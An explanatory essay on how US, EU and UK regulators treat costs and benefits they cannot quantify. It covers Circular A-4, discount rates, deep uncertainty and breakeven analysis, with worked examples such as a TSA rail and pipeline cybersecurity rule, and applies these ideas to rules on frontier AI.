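# How Regulators Handle Costs and Benefits They Cannot Quantify, and What This Means for Frontier AI Rules

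## What cost-benefit review asks of a regulator

Cost-benefit analysis of regulation is a method for judging a government rule before it takes effect. Officials list the rule's expected costs and benefits, express both in money as far as they can, and compare the totals. American presidents of both parties have required federal agencies to do this since 1981. An agency reports its results in a regulatory impact analysis, which a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews along with the rule. Quantifying an effect means stating it in numbers of any unit, such as deaths avoided or tonnes emitted, while monetizing it means stating it in money, which requires a price as well as a quantity.

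Many rules aim at effects that regulators cannot count or cannot put a price on. For example, nobody can count the terrorist attacks that a security rule prevented, and dignity has no market price. The problem is acute for rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because their main purpose is to prevent catastrophes without precedent. But agencies have worked around missing numbers for more than forty years. The instructions that bind them have always left some room for this, though how much has varied with the wording.

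### An imaginary rule, from draft to lawsuit

Suppose the batteries in one make of van sometimes catch fire, and the Department of Transportation (DOT) is considering whether to require manufacturers to fit an automatic cut-off. A million people ride in these vans, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying in such a fire each year. The cut-off would remove that risk at a cost of $160 million a year.

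The department's analysts first explain why the government should act at all. They then describe the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule and can differ considerably from the world today. If half of the manufacturers were about to fit the cut-off anyway, the rule would save half as many lives and cost half as much. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, advises analysts to report separately the changes that firms make early because they expect a rule and the changes that Congress has already ordered. Combining these with the rule's other effects can mislead readers about what the agency's own decision achieves. In the van example, we assume that no manufacturer would fit the cut-off without the rule.

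The regulator then identifies alternatives, which might include a cheap warning light or a cut-off in new vans only. Analysts compare them by net benefits, which are benefits minus costs. The ratio of benefits to costs is a poor guide, because a small measure with a high ratio may do less good overall than a larger one.

To price the avoided deaths, the analysts use the value of a statistical life. The name misleads, since the figure does not price any particular person. It scales up what people will pay for small reductions in risk, which economists infer mostly from the extra wages that dangerous jobs command, or from surveys. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one of them would live who would otherwise have died. That $14.2 million is the value that DOT gives for analyses with a base year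 of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, after adjustments for prices and real incomes. For the vans, the sum is short:

- 1,000,000 people × 1/100,000 = 10 expected deaths avoided per year
- 10 × $14.2 million = $142 million in benefits per year

The rule's monetized benefits are $18 million a year less than its cost. That comparison does not count the grief of families or the nightmares of surviving passengers.

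The cut-off starts saving lives at once, but the benefits of many rules come later. Analysts discount a benefit that arrives in *t* years by dividing it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual discount rate. They do this because money in hand today can earn a return and because people prefer good things sooner. The choice of *r* can determine the result. A benefit of $142 million that arrives in 30 years has a present value of about $78 million at 2 percent, $59 million at 3 percent and $19 million at 7 percent.

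Because the van rule's annual effect on the economy exceeds $100 million, the department must send OIRA a full analysis with the draft. OIRA's staff question the assumptions, pass the draft to other agencies for objections, and meet outsiders who ask to be heard, and they can send a weak rule back. The office is small for this work. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) cites a count of 58 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025 and puts the annual budget below $10 million. Both men worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, Graham as its head.

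Once OIRA clears the draft, the department publishes the proposal and its analysis and invites public comments, usually for about 60 days. Van makers might argue that the cut-off costs twice the estimate, and a burns charity might send medical evidence. The department has to answer the significant comments, revise the rule or the analysis where those comments have merit, and send the final version back to OIRA for review. Congress can still void the rule by a joint resolution, and a manufacturer can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary if the department's reasoning about costs and benefits is unsound.

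### What the instructions say about effects without a price

Whether the department may adopt a rule that is $18 million short depends on the test it has to meet. In February 1981, President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs, except where a statute ruled out that test. The order (text at the Reagan Library) also required each impact analysis to describe the benefits and costs that could not be expressed in money, but left open how these should count towards the test. In a 1981 article that the Cato Institute keeps online, a commentator complained that agencies had to demonstrate that benefits exceeded costs, but nobody had explained how to do so when many of both were unquantifiable.

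President Clinton replaced the Reagan order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force, with amendments. It requires an agency to make a "reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs", as quoted in *Circular No. A-4* (2023) from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OIRA's parent body. The order defines costs and benefits to include qualitative measures of effects that are hard to quantify but essential to consider. "Justify" is a looser test than "outweigh", so a transport secretary who explained why sparing the families is worth $18 million a year could adopt the van rule and comply. Responsibility for that judgement lies first with the agency because agencies have the expertise, according to *EO12866 amended by EO14215*, The Regulatory Group's consolidated text of the order. In 2011 President Obama expanded this discretion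 with an order that lets agencies consider, and discuss in words, values such as equity, human dignity and fairness.

The working manual for the short presidential orders is Circular A-4, which OMB first issued in September 2003. Its core instruction on missing numbers is that analysts must use professional judgement about how much unmonetized effects matter, because the option with the largest monetized net benefit is not necessarily the most efficient. They should present whatever figures they have, describe the effects they cannot quantify, list those effects in a summary table and highlight the most important. Where such effects are likely to matter, analysts should also calculate how large they would have to be to change the conclusion, which is called breakeven analysis.

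In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB replaced the circular with a version of more than 90 pages, which treated unmonetized effects at greater length and somewhat more sympathetically. OMB now warned that a materially incomplete monetized analysis does not adequately summarize a rule's effects on welfare. It told analysts to explain why they left an effect unquantified, to display the summary table prominently, and, where the obstacle was a lack of data, to outline research that would fill the gap. OMB thought that monetary values derived from individual choices would often misrepresent the full social value of dignity, civil liberties and justice. It also recognized that some costs are hard to quantify. A permitting rule, for example, may discourage new products or methods of production, and that cost can be substantial and very hard to measure. OMB had previously said that agencies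 should conduct breakeven analysis, but it now said only that they may consider it.

The change to the discount rate drew more criticism. According to Graham and Noe, OIRA once recommended 10 percent and later 7, and from 2003 it had agencies report results at both 3 and 7 percent because economists could not agree on a single rate. In 2023 OMB chose a single rate of 2 percent but allowed lower rates for effects many decades away. Graham and Noe report that most of OMB's peer reviewers and all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis preferred more than one rate. The 30-year example above suggests that the discount rate matters more for a rule against distant harms than anything in the passages on dignity, because lowering it from 7 to 2 percent multiplies the benefit by four.

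The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), which restored the 3 and 7 percent discount rates. The reversal changed less for effects that nobody can monetize, because both texts require analysts to describe such effects, tabulate them and say which matter most.

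Another part of the same order probably matters more to them. An agency that wants a new rule must identify ten existing ones for repeal, and for fiscal year 2025 the total cost of new rules, net of repeals, had to be below zero. Such a budget counts only costs and leaves out all benefits, including those that can be quantified. The van rule would need $160 million in offsetting savings whether it prevented ten deaths a year or a thousand.

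The 2003 circular is still in effect in late 2026, though its revision is under debate. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) repeats the view he gave as a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, that an update is justified, with some caveats. Graham and Noe expect future administrations to require several discount rates again, though perhaps not 3 and 7 percent. Greg Leiserson of the Tax Law Center at New York University proposes ending the requirement for formal analysis of rules on taxes, Social Security and other transfer programmes, a change that would not affect safety rules. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* summarizes his argument that the conventions of formal analysis make no sense for these rules and both slow and distort the work. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) excerpts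 a November essay in which Leiserson and his colleague Kathleen Bryant make the same argument.

Practice has lagged behind every version. Robinson, who has spent four decades writing and reviewing such analyses, notes that many for major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some don't quantify benefits. She does not claim to know why, but the possible reasons she lists include missing data, short deadlines and a reluctance to undermine the administration's favoured policies. Graham and Noe cite a survey by the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013, only two of which had fully quantified costs and benefits. It is therefore normal for an agency to be unable to quantify everything. Some rules are unusual because their unquantified benefits are the main reason for having them.

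### Who must do the analysis, and who need not

The requirement applies to federal agencies when they write rules with the force of law, and the full version applies only above the $100 million threshold. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, under which the van rule would have needed only a lighter assessment, but President Trump rescinded the change in January 2025. Some statutes forbid agencies to weigh costs. Graham and Noe give the example of the Delaney Clause, which bans food additives found to cause cancer, however small the risk. An agency can still add up the costs under such a statute, but it cannot base its decision on them.

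Congress does not have to produce an impact analysis for the laws it passes or the agency rules it voids. Between 1996 and early February 2026, 42 resolutions voiding agency rules became law, 38 of them signed by President Trump. Graham and Noe observe that cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in that procedure, so Congress can void a rule with positive net benefits and leave a wasteful one in place. The federal orders also don't cover state legislatures or state agencies, though some states impose similar duties on their own regulators. A technical standard that firms may ignore, or a safety policy that a company writes for itself, is not a regulation under the 1993 order, so no official has to show that its benefits justify its costs. These gaps are wide for frontier AI because much of its governance comes from statutes and voluntary commitments.

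For decades, the independent agencies, whose heads the president could not freely dismiss, did not have to send their rules to OIRA. They include the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some did economic analysis anyway because their own statutes or policies called for it. In February 2025, President Trump brought them under the 1993 order with *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (White House, 2025), which gave them at most 60 days to start submitting significant rules. A section of the American Bar Association had recommended extending review to these agencies since at least 1990. The Federal Reserve remains exempt for monetary policy but not for bank supervision. A federal rule on AI models would now go through OIRA whichever agency wrote it.

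The European Commission prepares impact assessments for its major legislative proposals, so the analysis comes before the statute is passed. Its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft assessments and can return them. Officials may compare options by cost-benefit analysis, by cost-effectiveness or by scoring them against several criteria, and they do not have to show that a proposal's monetized benefits exceed its monetized costs. The process is weaker at the amendment stage, because the European Parliament and the member states seldom assess their own changes to the proposal.

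British departments also assess both bills and secondary rules, with particular attention to the direct cost to business, and an independent Regulatory Policy Committee publishes opinions on the quality of the assessments. Under the Treasury's manual, the Green Book, officials describe the effects they cannot monetize alongside the ones they can. Its standard discount rate has long been 3.5 percent. Britain places a much lower value on preventing a death than the United States does. The figure for a road death has lately been a little over £2 million, so the ten lives in the van example would come to somewhat more than £20 million a year. The benefits of that rule fall just short of its costs at the American value, but would fall far short at the British one.

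## What makes a cost or benefit unquantifiable

Agencies call effects unquantifiable for several reasons, and the reason determines what they can do about it. For example, more research may supply a missing measurement, but it will not resolve an objection to putting a price on dignity. Five reasons come up often in rulemaking, and several can apply to a single rule.

### Five reasons for a missing number

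Some costs and benefits are unquantified because nobody has measured them yet. US fuel economy standards require carmakers to reach an average mileage across the vehicles they sell. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive them more, and officials must know how much more to estimate the fuel saved. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, lists this in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015) among many facts that such a rule depends on, along with how buyers will respond to higher prices and whether they will like the new cars less. These effects show up in sales records and odometer readings, so an agency with enough time and money can often find a usable figure. The law professor Richard Revesz has collected examples of effects that agencies once called unquantifiable and later quantified.

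In other cases officials can count the effect but have no agreed price for it. In 2012 the Department of Justice issued a rule to reduce rape in prisons, at a cost of about $500 million a year. By Sunstein's account, the department worked from a figure of 260,000 cases a year and priced a prevented case in two ways. A survey that asked people what they would pay to prevent one gave about $310,000. Compensation in court cases gave about $480,000 for an adult victim and $670,000 for a juvenile. The court figure for adults is more than 50% higher than the survey figure, and there is no market price to check either against. The rule also lacked a count of its effect, because the department did not say how many rapes it would prevent.

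Some people reject this kind of pricing on principle. In 2010 the same department revised its standards for accessible buildings and, among other changes, gave wheelchair users more room in public toilets. Part of the benefit is that people can use a toilet without help and without humiliation. An economist could ask wheelchair users what they would pay for that, but their answers would depend on how much money they had. Many people also think that nobody should have to bid for equal access, so for them even a carefully collected figure would measure the wrong thing.

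Officials may also know what could happen, and roughly how bad it would be, but have no defensible probability for it. Fuel economy standards raise this problem too, because they make climate disasters somewhat less likely by cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Farber (2022) notes in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change applies the label "deep uncertainty" to the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet if warming exceeds 3 degrees. Even with a perfect estimate of the damage to coastal cities, analysts would still need a probability to calculate the expected benefit of avoiding that collapse.

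Finally, the effect may depend on an adversary who adapts, as with the Transportation Security Administration's 2016 rule on airport body scanners. Unlike a storm, an attacker may change course in response to a defence. For example, an attacker might have a 60 percent chance of success at an airport and a 50 percent chance at a railway station, with equal harm. If scanners cut the chance at the airport to 10 percent, an analyst who ignores the station will credit them with a reduction of 50 percentage points. That figure is right if the attacker cares only about aircraft, but if he switches to the station, the true reduction is 10 points. Records of past attacks help little, because the attackers chose their targets under the old defences. If no attack follows, officials cannot easily tell whether the scanners deterred one or nobody was planning one. Rules against the misuse of AI models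 face the same difficulty, since a would-be attacker may turn to a model that the rules do not cover.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Missing probabilities have caused the longest theoretical dispute, because some economists and lawyers deny that a decision-maker can lack them. The distinction at issue goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fire insurer knows from experience roughly how many houses in ten thousand will burn next year. Nobody can assemble such a record for a nearly unique event. Later writers call this deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people can name the possible outcomes but cannot defend a probability for them.

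Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, listed matters for which he thought there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever": the prospect of a European war, the price of copper or the rate of interest in twenty years, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and even the weather only moderately so. War broke out in Europe in 1939, but that does not show what probability a careful forecaster should have given it in early 1937.

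Deep uncertainty comes in degrees. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein calls it bounded when experts can defend a range of probabilities. A range of 1.99 to 2 percent is very close to ordinary risk, while a range of 1 to 99 percent is almost no information. He distinguishes uncertainty of any degree from ignorance, in which people cannot even name the harms. Someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction but cannot say how likely this is faces uncertainty, not ignorance.

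American guidance in the 2003 Circular A-4 allows analysts who face very large scientific uncertainty to present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. Farber objects that the circular doesn't help them construct the scenarios or decide what to do with the results. He thinks catastrophes are especially likely to involve this kind of uncertainty because they are either unprecedented, like runaway AI, or extremely rare, like global pandemics.

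### The argument that deep uncertainty does not exist

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent concept in practical policymaking. If so, an agency could never truthfully report that it had no estimate of a probability, only that its estimate was poor.

He starts from Milton Friedman's claim that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". New Yorkers who insist that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow still take the train to work, which they would not do unless they thought the chance negligible.

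The same reasoning applies to a rule that costs $100 million and would certainly prevent a $10 billion disaster. If *p* is the probability of the disaster without the rule, the expected benefit is *p* × $10 billion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 1 percent. A regulator who decides by comparing benefits with costs is therefore acting as if *p* were above 1 percent when adopting the rule, and as if it were 1 percent or less when rejecting it.

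This gives only a threshold. To get an exact probability, theorists turned to betting. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy linked a person's degree of belief to the price at which she would take either side of a bet. If 30 cents is her fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, she believes in rain to degree 0.3. The Dutch book argument is meant to show that such beliefs must obey the laws of probability. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall.) In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, it runs roughly as follows:

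1. A person who believes a claim to degree *q* should be willing to bet on it or against it at the matching price.
2. If her prices break the laws of probability, a clever bettor can combine bets at those prices so that she loses whatever happens.
3. Her beliefs therefore expose her to a certain loss.
4. So she ought to have beliefs that obey the laws of probability.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial also to degree 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for each of two tickets, one that pays $1 if the statement is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. Together, the tickets cost her $1.02 and pay exactly $1.

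Critics usually attack the first premise on the grounds that a sensible person can refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins admits that backing away is a natural response to a stranger offering odd wagers, but he argues that people cannot do this in ordinary life. A pedestrian at a crossing must either walk or wait, and a policymaker who does nothing about climate change has also chosen an option. He writes that policymakers have "no backing away from the wager", and that if they choose wrongly, "reality will make a book against them". He concludes that officials already rely on implicit probabilities and should work on improving them.

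He is right that inaction is a choice with consequences, but that isn't enough to support his conclusion. The first premise requires a person to name a price at which she would take either side of a bet. A regulator only has to choose between the available options, which is a much weaker demand. His remark about reality also stretches the term "Dutch book". The victim of a Dutch book loses however events turn out, while a policymaker who guesses wrong has only been unlucky or mistaken, which can also happen to someone whose probabilities are perfectly consistent.

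Consistency also doesn't determine which probability to use. One official may put the chance of the $10 billion disaster at 0.01 percent and another at 20 percent. Both can avoid a Dutch book, yet the first should reject the $100 million rule and the second should adopt it. They lack evidence for choosing between these estimates, and the betting argument doesn't provide it.

Knight and Keynes had already granted much of the point about behaviour. Knight wrote that in a single isolated case it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Keynes thought the need to act compels us to overlook the "awkward fact" of our lack of knowledge and behave exactly as if we had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its probability. Friedman's "as if" describes this behaviour, but we still lack the knowledge.

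### Choosing without a single number

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, defend the older view. In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay points out that rational people do not bet on most things, partly because whoever offers the bet probably knows more than they do. The sensible answer to many questions is "I don't know". Before 2020, he and King wrote that we must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Kay still thinks it makes no sense to ask, before or after the event, how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was.

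Phillips-Robins's policymaker has to act, so declining bets is not an adequate reply. Kay's advice on action is a better one. He recommends working out a realistic account of how things should go, asking what could derail it, and choosing a plan that would survive those events, even if nobody can show that it is the best one. People can plan like this without writing down a probability, but it is harder to decide how much to spend on resilience without considering likelihood. A health ministry that stockpiles masks for one pandemic and not for five has made at least a rough judgement about likelihood.

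Others doubt that a forced estimate would be useful. The political theorist Jon Elster remarked that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would consider acting on it. Phillips-Robins replies that intuitions and rules of thumb are subject to the same biases as stated probabilities, and that officials can at least correct their estimates as they learn. This reply is persuasive for events such as hurricanes, which provide feedback, but much less so for an event that can happen only once. Vermeule (2015), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that an agency under genuine uncertainty may have good reason to make a choice but no reason to prefer one option over another. He concludes that even flipping a coin can be rational, but a choice made that way would not reveal any probability.

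A more exact reply is that a person's belief may be a range of probabilities. De Finetti assumed that anyone who won't buy a bet at some price will sell it at that price, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains. The statistician Cedric Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a full theory without it. Someone might pay at most 2 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a disaster happens, but refuse to sell one for less than 20 cents. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell. The probability she gives the disaster then ranges from 2 to 20 percent.

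A regulator who is forced to choose can still have a range of probabilities in mind. If her range for the disaster in the $100 million rule runs from 0.2 to 5 percent, the expected benefit is anywhere from $20 million to $500 million. She has to adopt or reject the rule, but neither choice shows that she holds a single probability above or below 1 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a test that distinguishes a range from a single probability. If she believed the probability was exactly 1 percent, she would be indifferent at $100 million and would adopt the rule at $99 million, whereas if she has a range, she will still be undecided at $99 million. The range can still settle some cases. She should adopt the rule at a cost of $15 million and reject it at $600 million, because those costs fall outside the range of expected benefits.

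Experiments also count against Friedman's claim that people act as if they assign probabilities to outcomes. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue. The second implies the reverse, because yellow appears in both options and cancels out. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Some experiments, however, have found this pattern to be rarer than textbooks suggest. Farber thinks that avoiding unknown odds may be irrational in a laboratory, where people know exactly what could be in the urn, but is more reasonable outside it, because when two models of a hazard give completely different answers, the true situation may resemble neither.

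Using a range of probabilities instead of a single number can lead someone to turn down a sure gain, as the philosopher Adam Elga illustrated with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the opposite. A person whose range for heads runs from 0 to 100 percent may refuse each bet when it is offered, although taking both would guarantee her $5. An agency that reviews rules one at a time could make the same mistake by rejecting two safeguards that each work under a different theory of the hazard. Elga argued that no decision rule for ranges could forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers found one that does, as he acknowledged in an erratum, but it has odd results in other problems.

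Regulators can coherently describe their evidence as deeply uncertain, but they must still choose. An agency can truthfully say that it has no defensible probability and still explain which probabilities would make its decision right. The argument from forced choice does rule out treating an unknown probability as zero, because zero is itself an estimate and often a bad one.

### Costs nobody can count

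Costs can be unquantifiable for the same reasons as benefits. Sunstein asks whether anyone knows what it will cost carmakers to reach an average of 40 miles per gallon five years from now. The hardest cost to estimate is usually forgone innovation, meaning the products and methods that a rule prevents anyone from developing. A company can tell a regulator what it will pay for safety tests, but it cannot list the ideas it would have had without the rule, and companies that were never founded because of the rule cannot submit comments.

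The gap could be very large for frontier AI. A licensing rule might delay a new model by six months and cost developers $50 million in tests and paperwork. If the model would have led to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, the delay would lead to 5,000 deaths, a loss of $71 billion at the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life. With a 1 percent chance of such a discovery, the expected loss is $710 million, far more than the cost of compliance, but with a 0.01 percent chance it is only about $7 million. Analysts have no record of similar models on which to base that probability, and another developer might have found the treatment anyway.

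Worst-case rules such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, still carry this cost. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He describes a technology whose harms and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion or more, with no probabilities for either. Refusing the technology avoids a possible loss of $900 billion but gives up a possible gain of the same size, so a regulator has no reason, from the figures alone, to prefer either course.

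## Breakeven analysis

A regulator who cannot defend a probability for a disaster can still calculate how probable it would have to be for a rule to break even. For a $100 million rule to prevent a $10 billion disaster, that threshold is 1 percent. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) describes breakeven analysis as the standard practice in the US government when nobody can quantify a rule's benefits. The calculation is easy, but officials then have to judge whether the true probability is above or below the threshold, and the result is only as good as their grounds for that judgement.

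### From sea otters to rare attacks

In *Unquantified Benefits* on Legal Planet, Farber adapts an example from Sunstein. A project would bring $60 million in benefits and cost $55 million, but it would also kill 1,000 sea otters, and nobody has put a dollar value on their lives. The $5 million surplus comes to $5,000 per otter. Officials should therefore stop the project if they think an otter's life is worth more than $5,000, and otherwise let it go ahead.

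The same calculation works for the van battery cut-off. Its quantified benefits fell $18 million a year short of its costs, and it would prevent ten deaths a year. It therefore breaks even if preventing the grief and trauma around each death is worth $1.8 million, on top of the $14.2 million for preventing the death itself.

For rules against rare events, the unknown is usually a probability. Let *C* be the annual cost of the rule, minus any benefits that analysts can monetize, and let *L* be the loss from one event. If the rule lowers the yearly probability of the event by *d*, its expected benefit is *d* × *L* a year. This equals the cost when

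*d* = *C* / *L*

Put another way, the rule breaks even if it prevents one event every *L* / *C* years. To break even, a rule that costs $50 million a year and guards against attacks that would each cost $5 billion has to lower the yearly probability of an attack by 1 percentage point, which is equivalent to preventing one attack a century.

The reduction *d* combines two unknowns, the chance of the event without the rule and the share of events the rule would stop. If the $5 billion attack has a 2 percent chance each year, the rule must stop half of such attacks to break even. If the chance is only 0.5 percent, even a rule that stopped every attack would not break even, because it would prevent only $25 million in expected losses a year.

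When two numbers are missing, analysts can report which combinations of them would make a rule break even. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023) gives an example in which a pollution rule costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths worth $190 million. The pollution also makes 100,000 people miss an average of two days of work or school a year. Nobody knows how many of those 200,000 days the rule would save, or what a day is worth. To cover the remaining $10 million, a day must be worth $50 if the rule saves all of them, $100 if it saves half and $500 if it saves a tenth. On a graph these points form a curve, and officials have to decide which side of it the true values are probably on.

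Analysts may be able to estimate the damage from a type of catastrophe but not how much a rule would change its probability. In the 2023 circular, the Office of Management and Budget also suggested that analysts could show how large the change would have to be for the rule to have positive net benefits, or for a different alternative to come out best. It told agencies not to imply certainty about whether net benefits are positive when such certainty is impossible. This guidance lapsed with the rest of the circular.

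### A rule against attacks on pipelines and railways

In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. The attack shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines serving the East Coast for a week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline and railway security as well as airport security, responded with emergency directives. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule for 293 operators: 115 pipeline operators, 73 freight railroads, 34 passenger railroads and transit systems, and 71 bus companies. The bus companies would mainly have to report incidents. The others would have to evaluate their defences every year, carry out a plan to protect critical systems and recover from attacks, and have independent assessors check the results.

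TSA (2024) put the cost at about $308 million a year, which is roughly $3 billion over ten years before discounting. It did not quantify the benefits. It took the annual cost for each sector and compared it with the losses from attacks of various sizes:

| Sector | Annual cost | Loss from one attack | Breaks even if the rule prevents one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight rail | $98.2 million | $1 billion | 10 years |
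| | | $10 billion | 102 years |
| | | $20 billion | 204 years |
| Passenger rail and transit | $125.7 million | $1 billion | 8 years |
| | | $2 billion | 16 years |
| | | $4 billion | 32 years |
| Pipelines | $83.7 million | $2 billion | 24 years |
| | | $10 billion | 120 years |
| | | $20 billion | 239 years |

The freight losses are based on an estimate by the railroads' trade association that a complete national shutdown would cost the economy more than $2 billion a day. At $2 billion a day, a $20 billion attack is equivalent to stopping every freight train in the country for ten days. For pipelines, TSA assumed that a widespread disruption would cost $1 billion to $2 billion a day. For transit, it described harms ranging from delays to derailments and collisions. TSA concluded that preventing even a small number of such incidents could justify the cost, and that the rule's benefits were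 likely to do so.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also requires estimates of how often attacks would succeed without the rule and how much less likely the rule would make them. If hackers would otherwise cause a $10 billion freight shutdown once every 50 years, the rule would have to stop about half of these attacks to break even. If they would cause one only every 200 years, stopping all of them would be worth $50 million a year, about half of the freight railroads' share of the rule's annual cost. TSA explained how separating networks, controlling access and patching software would make attacks less likely, but it provided neither estimate.

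The choice of scenario also affects how demanding the result sounds. Preventing one $20 billion rail attack every 204 years sounds like a much more modest claim for a set of security plans than preventing one $1 billion attack every ten years. But larger attacks are presumably rarer. If attacks that are 20 times as costly are also 20 times as rare, the rule is equally hard to justify in the first and third rows of the table.

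A better calculation would add up the benefits of preventing attacks of different sizes, and TSA acknowledged that the benefits would more likely come from such a combination. For example, the freight requirements' benefits would exceed their cost if they prevented a $1 billion attack every 20 years and a $10 billion attack every 200 years. Preventing each would be worth an average of $50 million a year, for a total of $100 million, slightly above the cost.

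The breakeven result also depends on the baseline. TSA used the full cost of the cybersecurity measures, including those that companies had already adopted by themselves or under the emergency directives. It also repeated the analysis with lower cost assumptions, which cut the freight cost by a third and lengthened the breakeven interval for a $1 billion attack from 10 to 15 years. An agency has to measure costs and prevented attacks from the same baseline, so if it leaves out the money that companies already spend, it must also leave out the protection that this money buys.

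A breakeven figure for a whole package can hide parts that are hard to justify. TSA considered covering only the largest operators, which would cost about $204 million a year, $104 million less than the proposal. To break even, extending the rule to the remaining operators would have to prevent an additional $1 billion attack about every ten years. TSA argued that small railroads should be included because they connect the large ones, so an attack on a small one could cause widespread disruption. That is sensible, but TSA did not weigh the benefit of preventing such disruption against the extra $104 million.

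TSA also considered requiring background checks for cybersecurity staff, executives and frontline pipeline workers, which would add about $1.8 million a year. The checks would break even if they prevented one $1 billion insider attack about every 550 years, but TSA left them out of the proposal and asked for comments on them. If TSA had used its own breakeven thresholds as a guide, it would have examined both options more closely.

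TSA had not finalized the rule as of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, which noted that the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay the rule and change its scope. The Department of Homeland Security's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three TSA actions for fiscal year 2026, and the rule is not among them.

### Thresholds that people can check

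Sunstein lists twenty American rules from 2011 to 2013 for which agencies used or planned some form of breakeven analysis, many of them meant to prevent terrorism. The more useful examples have thresholds that outsiders can compare with recorded data.

In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that bombers have used as an explosive. The department considered a repeat of the 1995 bombing of the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. It estimated the loss at $1.35 billion, counting $6 million per life plus the cost of the building and other direct expenses. The rule would cost $95.5 million a year, so it had to prevent one such attack every 14.1 years to break even.

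This is a demanding threshold. The United States had gone 16 years since Oklahoma City without another fertilizer bombing on that scale. If such attacks happened once every 16 years, a rule that stopped all of them would save about $84 million a year and still not break even. A single event is very weak evidence of a rate, and the next bomb might have killed more people. Even so, by using a real attack, the department gave readers something to argue with, which a round figure of $10 billion does not.

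Accident records can show how much harm occurs without a rule, which leaves only the rule's effectiveness in doubt. A 2011 proposal on loading and unloading tank trucks that carry hazardous materials would break even if it prevented about 40 percent of the relevant incidents at the affected firms. The Department of Transportation judged from published research and expert opinion that 40 percent was a reasonable assumption. At that rate the benefits would only equal the costs, so anyone who thought the assumption slightly optimistic had a reason to oppose the rule.

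The threshold for the 2012 prison rape standards was much easier to meet. The Department of Justice calculated that the standards would break even if they reduced the annual number of victims by 1,671, less than 1 percent of the total. The department should still have explained why it expected a reduction that large, and Sunstein criticizes it for not doing so. But a 1 percent reduction is easier to believe than a 40 percent one. The main doubt is whether prisons would change their behaviour or only their paperwork, and later surveys of prisoners could help to answer that.

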